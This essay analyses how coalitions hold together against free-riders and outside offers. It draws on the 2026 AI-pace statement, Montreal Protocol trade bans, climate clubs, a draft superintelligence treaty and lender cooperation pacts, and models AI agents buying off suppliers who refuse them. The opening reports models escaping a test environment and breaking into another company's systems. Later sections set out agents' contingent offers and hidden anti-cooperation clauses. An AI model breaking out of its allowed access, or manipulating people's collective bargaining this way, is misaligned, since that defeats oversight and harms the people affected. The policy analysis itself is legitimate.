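In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

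No one who signed the open letter promised to slow down, even conditionally, which probably helped it attract so many names. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argues that people could support the letter whether or not they thought the time for a slowdown had come. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but they would be less likely to endorse a walkout by their own staff.

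The signatures still give some idea of whether a threshold at every lab might be met. By one count that thezvi quotes, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and DeepMind. Support from xAI was conspicuously missing. The statement committed its signatories to nothing, yet 267 of the first 1,134 chose to remain anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

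Others have since asked the labs for an actual agreement. Hassabis proposed a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and a coordinated slowdown between labs if the body found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. In September, five state legislators called on all frontier labs to negotiate a common framework for pacing development that third parties could verify, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The legislators did not specify how many labs would have to join before the framework took effect, or what should happen to a lab that stayed out and kept training while the others slowed down. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree to.

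## Trade measures against non-members

A lab that stays out of a joint pause can still deal with everyone, including the labs that have paused, unless those labs refuse to deal with it. A trade measure against non-members is a ban or tariff that the members of an agreement apply to those outside it. The best-known example is in the Montreal Protocol. Nearly every country has joined that treaty, and economists disagree about how much the trade measure contributed to that.

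### What the Montreal Protocol banned

The Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams and for cleaning electronics, along with other chemicals that destroy ozone. Article 4 restricts trade with countries that have not joined. In the original 1987 wording, UNEP's *Article 4* (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme), the restrictions start with the chemicals and extend in stages to the goods that depend on them. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how members applied them:

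| Trade with non-members | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the main CFCs and halons | Ban | In force from January 1990 |
| Selling them | Ban, at first only for developing members | In force for all members from January 1993 |
| Buying goods that contain them | Ban on listed goods | List in force from May 1992, with a year to comply |
| Buying goods made with them but not containing them | Members to study whether a ban was feasible | Dropped in 1993 |
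| Technology for making or using them | Members to discourage exports and give no new subsidies | No fixed date |

The list covered refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols, fire extinguishers, insulation boards and some raw materials for plastics. A ban on goods made with CFCs would have covered many more goods, because manufacturers also used the chemicals to make products such as circuit boards and frozen food. But a panel of experts found that traces would be very expensive to detect in some goods and undetectable in others, so members gave up the idea.

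Members that exported the chemicals also had a reason to want the countries they sold to to join. Each member's limit applied to its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so those exports counted against the exporter's own limit.

The bans penalized uncontrolled use of the chemicals, so a country could escape them without joining. Under the current version of UNEP's *Article 4*, members may trade with a non-member if they have determined that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted data to show this. Colombia was the subject of one such decision, according to the list accompanying UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that a small standing committee assessed the data from countries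 seeking an exemption.

The same rule applies whenever members add chemicals to the treaty. A country that has ratified the Protocol but not a later amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals in that amendment. In 1997 the Protocol had 163 members, but only 72 had ratified the 1992 Copenhagen amendment.

### How a ban can make joining worthwhile

Scott Barrett's treaty models predicted that few countries would stay in a valuable agreement, but he has argued since the 1990s that banning trade with non-members can reverse this result. Under such a ban, a country that stays out loses its trade with every member, and that loss grows as more countries join. Once membership is large enough, the loss exceeds what the country saves by free-riding.

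*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives an example with five countries. Each can keep 5 or contribute it to a public good that gives 2 to every country, itself included. Trade with each partner is worth 3. Without a trade ban, all five trade freely whether or not they contribute. With a ban, contributors trade only with each other, and non-contributors trade only with each other.

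| Other countries that contribute | No ban: contribute | No ban: do not | Ban: contribute | Ban: do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |

Without a ban, a country always gains 3 by not contributing. With a ban, it should contribute if at least three of the other four do. There are now two stable outcomes. Either all five countries contribute and get 22 each, or none do and they get 17 each. If all five contribute, the ban interrupts no trade.

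The tipping point is the number of other members at which a country starts to gain by joining. It equals half the number of other countries, plus the net cost of contributing divided by twice the value of trade with one partner. Here that is 2 + 3/6, or 2.5, so a country gains by joining once three others have. If trade were worth only 1 per partner, the tipping point would be 3.5, and a country would join only after all four others had. If total trade with the others were worth less than the net cost of contributing, a country would not gain by joining even if all the others had.

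In this model, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A government that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not should therefore stay out. The first country to join does especially badly, because it has to contribute and loses all its trading partners. An entry threshold set at the tipping point removes this risk, and Barrett and Dannenberg think the Montreal Protocol's threshold served this purpose.

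### Whether the ban brought countries in

Supporters of the ban cite South Korea most often. Its factories made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent a year later, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected that giving up the chemicals would cost far more than it would receive in aid. But in 1989 it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion, much of which depended on access to American and European markets, and members were considering a ban on goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992, a year before members abandoned the idea. The threat of this second ban may have been enough to make South Korea join, even though nobody could have enforced it.

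The OECD lists other reasons South Korea joined, including aid, ten extra years for developing countries to comply, help with new technology, and clear signs that multinational companies were giving up the chemicals.

There is also some statistical evidence. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016) models governments that decide in each period whether to join a treaty, and uses ratification dates to estimate whether each new member made others more or less eager to join. Barrett and Dannenberg report Wagner's finding that, because of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, early ratifications led other countries to ratify. One would expect this if a tipping point existed, but the evidence is mainly about when countries joined, and some might have joined eventually without a ban.

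The strongest reason to doubt that the trade ban was enough is that hardly any developing countries except Mexico had joined before 1990, although the 1987 Montreal Protocol already contained the restrictions. India and China, with almost 40 per cent of the world's people, said they would join only if richer countries paid enough of the cost. In London in 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. It started with $160 million for three years, and members added $80 million to cover India and China. Membership then grew quickly.

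The OECD thinks the two measures worked together. The fund brought in India and China, which left the remaining outsiders with a much smaller market, and the ban then gave nearly all of them good reason to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* similarly describes outsiders whose market for refrigerants kept shrinking. If this is right, the ban could not have produced the coalition by itself, because someone had to pay the countries with large home markets to join.

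Another explanation is that CFCs were easy to replace. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by tracking 14 molecules that experts considered the best substitutes. Few patents or scientific articles mentioned them before 1987. Mentions then rose by about 400 per cent in patents and 500 per cent in articles, relative to mentions of similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second method gave smaller increases of 135 and 180 per cent. The rise was gradual, whereas companies that had been hiding a breakthrough would probably have filed many patents as soon as the treaty was signed.

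Cheap substitutes therefore do not explain why countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, although they already existed for some uses, such as aerosols. They may still explain why many countries joined in the 1990s, when substitutes were cheaper than expected. The ban on trade with non-members could have indirectly helped lower their price. Dugoua argues that the ban made the treaty binding, which gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes.

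Countries also had a direct interest in protecting their people from skin cancer. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries and were large enough for some influential ones to act alone. Barrett takes the same view of the industrial countries. For them, the trade ban was mainly useful for stopping production from moving abroad, and the OECD found very few cases of this.

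Trade measures also seem to help outside the original treaty. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* found that, among 647 environmental agreements, those with provisions restricting economic activity had more amendments. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman found that countries ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster after signing trade deals that committed them to take part in the Protocol. Both findings are correlations, and governments that already wanted strong environmental rules may have been more willing to write them into trade deals.

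### Climate clubs

The Montreal ban covered a narrow set of chemicals and products. Greenhouse gases come from almost every industry, so the economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader measure in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a common minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into a product, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

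Nordhaus simulated this with 15 regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, the only stable groups cut emissions very little. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent was enough for a large and stable club. At $100 a ton, even a 10 per cent tariff could not bring every region in. A more ambitious agreement costs its members more, so a heavier penalty is needed to keep them from leaving.

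Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), compared this with carbon tariffs, which charge imports for the emissions from making them. Adding the best possible carbon tariffs to existing trade policy did little to reduce global emissions. A foreign steel mill can avoid such a tariff by selling its steel at home. Tariffs used as a penalty that a country could escape by joining the club were much more effective, although the results depended on which countries founded it. The founding members need to have markets that outsiders depend on.

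Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with their own tariffs. He imagines that all countries agree in advance to forbid retaliation against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg think this agreement would not be credible, since a country facing a tariff would do better to retaliate.

In their model, the outcome depends heavily on whether non-members may retaliate. A country can gain a little from a tariff if its partner does not respond with one, so if retaliation is forbidden, joining a club can be profitable even for the first member. In some cases, joining is every country's best choice whatever the others do. If retaliation is allowed, the first member faces a trade war with everyone else. At best, the result is then a game with a tipping point, and some groups that would have succeeded without retaliation are bound to fail.

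A club could take a milder approach by lowering tariffs between its members and leaving those on outsiders unchanged. Barrett and Dannenberg expect this to have less effect, because most tariffs are already low, leaving little to cut.

### Groups that voted to link trade and contributions

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the game with retaliation on students at two German universities. The four main versions had 100 participants each, in groups of five. Each group began with five rounds in which trade did not depend on contributions. Before each of the next four sets of five rounds, the group voted on whether to link trade to contributions. The payoffs were either those in the table above or a version in which trade was worth 1 per partner.

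In half of the groups, a single vote imposed the link on everyone, and nobody had to contribute. In the other half, the link needed enough votes to pass the tipping point (three when trade was worth 3 and four when it was worth 1), and those who voted for it then had to contribute.

| | One vote imposes the link | Enough votes to pass the tipping point, with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Trade worth 3 per partner | 19 of 20 groups tried the link; 15 succeeded | 19 of 20 tried it; almost all succeeded |
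| Trade worth 1 per partner | All 20 tried it; fewer than half succeeded | Three quarters tried it and succeeded |

More groups tried the link in the first vote when one person could impose it, especially when trade was worth little. Support then wavered in those groups but grew in groups whose members had to commit themselves. By the end, at least as many groups were using the link under this stricter rule, and they earned more on average.

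A group that wants to use a trade ban should therefore first collect enough binding promises to pass the tipping point. The experiment did not test whether people would carry out a ban that hurt them, because the computer cut off trade between the two camps automatically.

### Bans that members may not carry out

A trade ban usually hurts the members too, since they lose customers and suppliers. Once a country has decided to stay out, members might prefer to trade with it after all. If the country expects this, the ban will not persuade it to join. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy.

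Members of the Montreal Protocol were cautious about restricting trade. A country could opt out of the ban on listed goods by objecting to the list. By the time bans on goods containing the later chemicals were due, members had decided the bans were not worth the effort. In 1997 members rejected a proposal to stop trading with countries that failed to license their imports and exports of the chemicals. Victor says members were reluctant to adopt tougher penalties partly because some were unsure they could comply themselves.

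A trade ban is most credible when it covers something members would want to keep out anyway. The original ban met this condition because members were closing their own CFC factories, and imports from non-members would have undercut the remaining industry and made the closures pointless. General tariffs serve members' interests less well, since they also make ordinary goods more expensive for members' own consumers.

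A successful trade ban also costs members little, because few non-members are left to apply it to. But the ban only works if outsiders expect members to enforce it while membership is still growing, when it costs members the most.

Trade law also limits these measures. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have generally promised not to ban one another's goods or treat some members worse than others. The rules make exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources, unless they are disguised protectionism. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the WTO's position on climate tariffs as ambiguous, but infer from past rulings that it would look more favourably on a measure taken by many countries together than on one imposed by a single country. The Montreal exemption probably helps here too, because it lets a non-member that meets the same standards as members trade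 on the same terms.

Negotiators still see such bans as useful. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* urged those drafting a plastics treaty to consider a complete ban on importing plastics, and the materials used to make them, from countries that do not join.

### When the outsider punishes the members

Outsiders can use trade in the same way against an agreement they dislike. In April 2025, a committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan to limit emissions from large ships and charge those that exceeded the limits. Governments were due to adopt it in October.

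A week before the October vote, the United States threatened countries that supported the plan. The possible penalties included barring their ships from American ports, charging them extra port fees, restricting visas for their crews and imposing sanctions on officials. The plan had won a large majority in April, but on 17 October governments voted 57 to 49 to put off the decision for a year. The American threats were not the only cause, since Saudi Arabia had proposed the delay and oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose the plan.

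A threat like this can be cheaper than a bribe, because an outside buyer has to pay members who accept a bribe to leave but pays nothing to those who give in to a threat. The threat also works best against a small group. The United States could punish a handful of countries without much harm to itself, but closing its ports to ships from 60 countries would have badly disrupted its own trade. Each supporter therefore had more to fear if it expected the others to back down. A group facing such threats might do better to commit its members together, as the successful groups in the experiment did, before the outsider can pressure them one at a time.

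### Non-members in a draft superintelligence treaty

Several proposals for AI treaties include trade measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. It would prohibit the development of AI that is much smarter than humans at every intellectual task until the world could develop it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and members would limit AI training and accept inspections of their data centres.

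Only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The draft distinguishes between buyers as follows:

| Goods | Buyer in a member country | Buyer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Approval by all members of the executive council | Presumption of denial |
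| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | No restriction under this article | Authorisation and tracking |

The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter than those for AI chips because the equipment lasts longer. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a country that joined, built its own factories, and then left could keep making chips.

Scher and colleagues see access to chips as an incentive to join, and it could be a powerful one while a few companies dominate the industry. They note that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips and that only ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. Outsiders could still rent computing power from data centres inside the coalition, where inspectors would monitor what they did. According to the draft's notes, members could ban this as well if necessary.

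Besides trade measures, the draft would let members impose sanctions on any country, whether or not it had joined, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could sabotage or destroy the hardware. Other members would promise not to retaliate. This resembles the promise in Nordhaus's model, but it would not bind a country outside the agreement, which is the one most likely to retaliate.

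The Montreal Protocol could tolerate a few outsiders for a time because small amounts of CFCs did little damage. Scher and colleagues think that one country building superintelligence would endanger everyone. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before China caught up, and a pause by both might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. Gradually persuading most countries to join a ban would therefore not be enough, which helps explain why the draft also provides for the use of force.

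Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country. This is plausible if the two agree, since few countries could manage without trading with either. The ban puts much less pressure on the United States and China to join, because their membership is what makes it effective. China also has its own chip industry, though it is less advanced.

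### Ten suppliers who trade with one another

The ten suppliers could try a ban of their own. Suppose they also do business with one another, perhaps by sharing archives or commissioning work, and each supplier gains 1 from each partner. The ban stops suppliers who refuse to sell to the agents from dealing with those who leave the refusal, so each group deals only with its own members.

If all ten refuse, each nets 4 from the refusal and 9 from her partners, for a total of 13. A supplier who leaves alone still gets the concession, worth 6, but loses all her partners. The agents would have to offer her more than 7. The price changes as others leave:

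| Others who have left | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving, before any offer | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 6 | More than 7 |
| 1 | 12 | 7 | More than 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | More than 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | More than 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | None |

The ban ends free-riding, so the two spare members stay. If the agents win over three suppliers in turn, and each supplier considers only those who have already left, the agents pay 7.10, 5.10 and 9.10, or 21.30 in total. That is about five times the 4.10 they would need without a ban, but well below the 60 they would save.

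Getting several suppliers to leave together is much cheaper. If four are leaving, the refusal fails and each has three partners outside it. A supplier who expects the other three to go needs only a little more than 1 to join them. If five are leaving, she needs nothing, because she gets 4 by leaving with the others and 3 by staying behind with five members whose refusal has failed. All five would have been better off if everyone had stayed, since each would have kept 13.

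The agents can bring this about with contingent offers. They promise each of five suppliers enough to make leaving worthwhile if fewer than five go: 7.10 for leaving alone, 5.10 if one other leaves, 9.10 if two others do, and 1.10 if three others do. If all five leave, the agents owe nothing. Leaving is now the best choice for each of the five whatever the other four do, so all five leave and the agents pay nothing. The remaining five soon follow, because each would get 2 by staying and 5 by leaving.

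The ban works well against an offer to one supplier but poorly against an offer to half the group, because suppliers that leave together can trade with one another. It would hold up better if leavers could not replace what they had lost, for example if the suppliers' business with one another depended on a shared platform that stayed with the members. Leavers would then get nothing from one another, and the agents would have to target eight suppliers instead of five to break the refusal for almost nothing. Access to AI chips could work like this for countries, as long as outsiders could not make good chips among themselves.

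A ban also makes the refusal harder to start. A supplier who refuses alone ends up with −2, while one who stays out with the other nine gets 9 from trading with them. Joining becomes worthwhile only when six others have joined, so the pact should take effect only once at least seven suppliers have signed up. The remaining three would then want to join too.

The suppliers would still have to carry out the ban. If one leaves and the other nine stop dealing with her, each of the nine loses a partner worth 1 and gets 12 instead of 13. They would all gain by forgiving her, just as Barrett's countries would gain by not punishing a leaver. If she expects to be forgiven, she no longer needs an extra 7 to make leaving worthwhile, because she would keep all her partners and get 15 outside the refusal instead of 13 inside it. The ban deters her only if the members have bound themselves to it in advance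 or have some other reason to stop dealing with her, such as taking over her customers.

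## Contracts that forbid separate deals

The suppliers could sign a contract that forbids separate deals, instead of banning trade with leavers. Lenders already do this through cooperation agreements, in which each lender promises not to make a separate deal with their common borrower. The best-known example, which began in 2024, united some of the world's largest investment firms against Optimum Communications, an American cable company.

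### How a borrower divides its lenders

Suppose a company worth 60 owes 10 to each of ten lenders. If they share the 60 equally, each gets 6. But the loan contract lets a majority change its terms, so the company offers six of them the chance to swap their claims of 10 for claims of 8 that rank ahead of the other lenders' claims. The six will collect 48, which leaves the other four with 3 each, and the company has cut its debt from 100 to 88. Every lender wants to be among the six, so each has a reason to talk to the company before the others do.

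Bankers call this swap an uptier. In a dropdown, the company moves valuable assets into a subsidiary that its lenders cannot reach and borrows against them there. Rothenberg, in *Cooperation Agreements 101*, attributes the surge in cooperation agreements mainly to lenders who had been shut out of such deals. The Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2026) traces the agreements to a three-page document from SpectraSite's restructuring. Optimum claims that lenders formed 45 cooperation groups in the United States in 2024, up from an average of four a year from 2018 to 2023.

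### What the lenders promise each other

The members' central promise is that they will not negotiate alone. Octus, a credit research firm, describes a typical agreement in which, for a set period, members may negotiate or approve only the kind of deal with the borrower that the agreement allows. Some agreements go further and forbid individual lenders to communicate with the borrower at all (Troutman Pepper, 2024), so a member who complies will not hear a private offer.

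The group then needs a way to accept a deal. Most agreements require a two-thirds vote, which also binds the members who voted against. In the example, the company would need seven lenders instead of six. That alone would not help the minority much, since seven lenders could approve a swap that favoured themselves. Members therefore often promise to support a deal only if it does not harm the rights or interests of other members, as Cadwalader's *Cooperation Agreements Under Fire* (2026) explains.

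This equality has limits. Rothenberg warns, in a primer republished by Mondaq, that founding members may get materially better terms than those who join later, which works like a refund bonus for early pledges. The Harvard roundtable also describes "offensive" agreements, in which a bare majority of lenders works with the borrower's owners to take value from everyone else. For lenders outside the group, such an agreement is itself a separate deal.

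A member could still escape the agreement by selling its debt to someone who hasn't signed it, so members may sell only to each other, to a buyer who signs, or to a dealer who will pass the debt on. Any further debt that a member buys also falls under the agreement. The drawback for members is that some investors would rather not buy debt with these restrictions, as Alston & Bird (2024) point out.

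If a member breaks the agreement, the others can seek damages and ask a court to undo the breach. A forbidden sale is also void, so the outsider gets nothing for its money. A fine alone would be weaker, because a rich outsider could pay it. Voiding the sale works well for debt, because a court can decide who owns a loan, but it would work badly for a supplier's data once the agents had copied it.

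Borrowers have tried to prevent cooperation pacts among their lenders in advance. CreditSights' *Market Alert Anti Coop Language Debuts* found a clause, hidden among a loan contract's provisions about electronic signatures, in which lenders promised never to join such a pact. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Cooperation, Not a Cartel* (2025), lenders have generally rejected these clauses when borrowers proposed them. AI agents could put a similar promise into ordinary purchase contracts long before any supplier thought of refusing. A large lender can reject the clause and lend elsewhere, but a freelance photographer who needs the sale might well sign.

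### Optimum and its lenders

Optimum, formerly Altice USA, sells broadband and television. The billionaire Patrick Drahi controls about 94 per cent of its shareholder votes. Investors were eager to lend when Optimum raised its debt, so it obtained contracts that allowed deals treating lenders unequally, with majority consent. In April 2024, lenders began approaching it about such deals, and one proposed a dropdown without being asked. On 3 July 2024, a group of lenders signed a cooperation agreement. Optimum says the group holds 99 per cent of its loans and bonds.

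The fullest public account of the agreement is ION Analytics' *Optimum Communications claims its creditors control leveraged finance market in antitrust attack*. It relies on allegations by Optimum, which had not seen the agreement. Optimum believes that any deal needs two-thirds support across the classes of debt, so a minority in one class can block a deal about another. Members may not sell their debt back to Optimum, and those who break the terms face indemnity claims. The agreement was to last 18 months, with an option for 18 more.

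Optimum says its talks with individual lenders then stopped. It says some lenders told it privately that they were interested in a deal but that the agreement barred them from even discussing one. If that is true, the agreement kept lenders in the group who might otherwise have left.

Optimum still borrowed $1 billion elsewhere in July 2025, against its networks in the Bronx and Brooklyn. It says it paid about two percentage points more interest than usual for a loan of that quality, and blames the pact, whose members it says make up 88 per cent of the market for lending to risky companies. Cleary Gottlieb argues that the loan shows Optimum had other sources of credit.

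On 25 November 2025, Optimum sued the lenders, calling them "a classic illegal cartel" that was boycotting it and fixing the price of its debt. It asked the court to award triple damages and declare the pact void. In February 2026, the lenders asked the judge to dismiss the case (Bloomberg Law, *Apollo, BlackRock, Oaktree Ask Judge to Toss Altice Lawsuit*, 2026). They argued that Optimum was wrongly trying to stop creditors from working together when a borrower wants to renegotiate, and that courts in similar cases had found that antitrust law did not apply. The judge let both sides continue gathering evidence while she considered the motion.

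Later that month, Optimum also accused the lenders of using hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of legal business to force the law firm Kirkland & Ellis to stop advising it on its debt, according to Octus' *Litigation Coverage*. It said they had also pressed at least two other firms not to take over. If so, the lenders had extended their refusal to law firms that helped Optimum.

In June, Optimum tried to make holding out more expensive, using measures that didn't require it to win over any member of the group. It announced a deal to move its eastern cable networks and its stake in Lightpath, a fibre business, into a subsidiary beyond the lenders' reach, according to Fierce Network's *Optimum moves to protect Eastern US assets as debt standoff drags on*. Investors would put in $300 million, and Octus reported that they would be owed two and a half times their money if the existing lenders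 enforced their claims. Bloomberg Tax's *Bondholders Rocked by $4 Billion Tax Threat in Optimum Feud* (2026) reports that the company also warned that such enforcement could trigger more than $4 billion in taxes.

The lenders responded on 28 September by suing Optimum and Drahi. They asked a New York court to undo several transactions that they said had moved assets out of their reach to benefit Drahi and other insiders (Musset (2026), in *Les créanciers de l'ex-Altice USA attaquent Patrick Drahi*). Optimum says the allegations have no merit. It was also short of time, with more than $6 billion of debt due in 2027, according to Neenan (2026), in *Creditors Sue Optimum, Allege Fraudulent Schemes to Address Billions in Debt*.

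By 21 October the two sides were close to a settlement, according to press reports summarized in *Debt-Plagued ISP Optimum Close to Handing the Keys to Lenders, Resolving Litigation* (Hearn, 2026). Lenders including Apollo, Oaktree and JPMorgan Chase would take control of the company, and the litigation would end. The main question left was what Drahi would get for his stake.

They had still not announced a deal by 2 December. Optimum had skipped about $102.5 million of interest due on 16 November and another $76 million due on 1 December. It had 30 days to make each payment before formally defaulting. *Optimum risks default after missing a $76 million payment* (Hooke, 2026) reported that the company said it wanted flexibility while it negotiated. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October that Optimum was considering bankruptcy.

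The pact seems to have kept its members for about two years, even though there were many of them and some apparently wanted to negotiate. In June 2026, five months after the pact's first term was due to end, Bloomberg Tax still described the creditors as united.

It is less clear that the pact is why the lenders would get the company, since lenders often end up owning a business that cannot repay them, with or without a cooperation agreement. The pact more plausibly changed how they will share it, because Optimum could not easily reward a majority at the expense of the rest. If the deal goes through, the court will never decide whether the pact was legal, as Cleary Gottlieb predicted a month after the suit began.

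The lenders also had advantages that the ten suppliers lack. They lost relatively little by refusing, since they had already lent the money and Optimum went on paying interest until November 2026. A supplier that refuses loses income from the first day. The lenders also expect to deal with one another again at the next troubled company. Optimum complains that they are afraid to break with the group because their rivals might exclude them from the next pact. That fear may have held the group together as much as the contract did.

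### How large a penalty the suppliers need

Suppose all ten suppliers sign a contract to refuse to sell. Anyone who leaves the contract forfeits a penalty *P*, and only those who keep refusing get the concession. The agents need three suppliers to sell.

A supplier whose exit is decisive gives up 4 and loses *P*, so the agents must pay her a little more than *P* + 4. Buying out three suppliers therefore costs a little more than 3(*P* + 4). Alternatively, the agents can make contingent offers to four, as they could without a penalty. All four leave, so no exit is decisive. Each would get −2 by staying, so the agents need to pay each only a little more than *P* − 2, or a little more than 4(*P* − 2) in total.

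| Penalty | Three decisive leavers | Four non-decisive leavers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 12 |
| 10 | 42 | 32 |
| 16 | 60 | 56 |
| 17 | 63 | 60 |
| 20 | 72 | 72 |
| 25 | 87 | 92 |

With 60 at stake, the penalty must be at least 17, because the agents will use whichever attack is cheaper. A penalty of 16 makes flat offers unprofitable but not contingent ones.

A penalty of 17 is enough only if the suppliers expect the refusal to hold. If they expected it to fail, each would leave for a little over 15, and the agents could buy three of them for about 45. *P* has to be 22 to prevent this, the figure given earlier for a pact with two spare members.

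Without the spare members, the agents would need to buy only one supplier, and the penalty would have to be at least 56.

The penalty also has to grow with what the agents stand to save. If they had 600 at stake and the refusal was still worth only 4 to each supplier, *P* would have to be 196. Few people would risk forfeiting 196 for a gain of 4, especially if illness or debt might force them to leave. If the suppliers would catch only half of those who sold in secret, the penalty would have to double.

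### Deposits

A penalty deters only people who can pay it. In 2009, Gerber and Wichardt proposed a solution for groups that have no court to enforce their promises. Each member pays a deposit in advance and gets it back only after doing her part. If anyone does not pay, the others get their deposits back and the scheme does not start.

In the four-person fund described earlier, a student gained 12 points by keeping her 20, because contributing them would have returned only 8. If keeping them also means forfeiting a deposit of more than 12, she does better to contribute. Everyone earns more when all four contribute, so each has a reason to pay the deposit. Cherry and McEvoy later found in laboratory tests that deposits raised cooperation, but in such experiments nobody offers to reimburse a player who forfeits one.

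The agents would do that, so each supplier's deposit has to be 17, more than four times what she hopes to gain, and the group has to find someone trustworthy to hold 170 in total. Poorer suppliers may be unable to join, and they are probably the ones the agents could tempt most easily.

The size of the deposit needed also depends on who receives forfeited deposits. If the suppliers who stay divide them, staying becomes more attractive each time someone leaves. Suppose the agents buy suppliers one at a time, and each supplier considers only who has already left. The first supplier costs *P* + 4, the second *P* + 4 + *P*/9, and the third *P* + 4 + *P*/4. The necessary deposit falls from 17 to a little over 14.

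But the members who stay could then do better if the refusal fails than if it succeeds. With a deposit of 15, three leavers would forfeit 45 in total. The other seven would end up with about 4.4 each after their losses, slightly more than the 4 they would get from winning. They would have little reason to talk a wavering colleague out of leaving.

### Strike pay and union fines

Unions use both payments and penalties. The United Auto Workers paid strikers $500 a week during its 2023 strike against the Detroit carmakers. A worker who goes back to work loses that income, so strike pay deters returning as much as a penalty of the same size. If a fund paid each supplier the 2 she loses by refusing, the necessary penalty would fall from 17 to 15.

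A penalty costs the group nothing as long as everybody stays, whereas the fund would have to pay out 20 in total. But strike pay, unlike a threatened fine, helps members who might otherwise leave because they cannot pay the rent.

American unions can also fine members who cross a picket line and, since a 1967 Supreme Court ruling, sue to collect. But in 1985 the court upheld a ban on union rules against resigning during a strike. A worker can therefore avoid the fine by resigning before returning to work. A lender cannot get out of a cooperation agreement so easily, because the agreement still binds its debt after a sale. A supplier's contract would need a similar rule to keep her promise to refuse in force even if she left the group.

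### Sharing what the buyer pays

Members can also agree that any private payment to one of them belongs to all of them. A supplier who leaves would then have to divide what she receives among all ten suppliers. The contract cannot require the agents to treat everyone equally, because the agents have not signed it.

She then keeps only a tenth of her payment, so the agents must pay her more than 40 to make up for the 4 she loses. Paying three people to leave costs more than 120. The agents have only 60 at stake, so they cannot afford any simple offer.

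The clause also makes contingent offers much harder to use. Without it, the agents could approach four suppliers and pay them almost nothing. With it, a supplier who stays while three others leave gets a tenth of what the agents owe those three, so she may prefer to stay. To make leaving the best choice whatever the others do, the agents would have to approach seven suppliers and pay just over 40 in total, or approach nine and pay almost nothing. They would also have to promise to pay more than 120 if exactly three left. Suppliers who doubted that anyone would pay 120 to save 60 would have no reason to leave.

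On these numbers, the clause does more to hold the group together than a modest penalty would, and nobody has to risk their savings. But a supplier who leaves can hide what she receives. The agents could give her brother a job, move her work to the top of the search results or promise her business next year. The other suppliers would have trouble proving that these were payments, and even more trouble collecting a tenth each. A penalty for leaving avoids this problem because the group has to prove only that she sold.

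### Who pays for enforcement

Someone has to watch for secret sales, hold the deposits and go to court. In a 2009 article on treaties, McEvoy and Stranlund found that making members pay for monitoring can produce larger agreements. In Barrett's example with a cost of 4 and a benefit of 3, only two countries cooperate. If each member also pays 3 for monitoring, two members no longer gain by cooperating, so the group needs a third. An agreement that forms can therefore achieve more, but the extra cost makes some agreements no longer worth making.

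The suppliers would not benefit in this way, because paying for monitoring would reduce their gains without changing how many of them must refuse. If each member had to pay 1 for as long as she stayed, leaving would save her that cost, and the necessary penalty would rise from 17 to 18. The suppliers should collect the money when members sign, so that nobody can avoid it by leaving.

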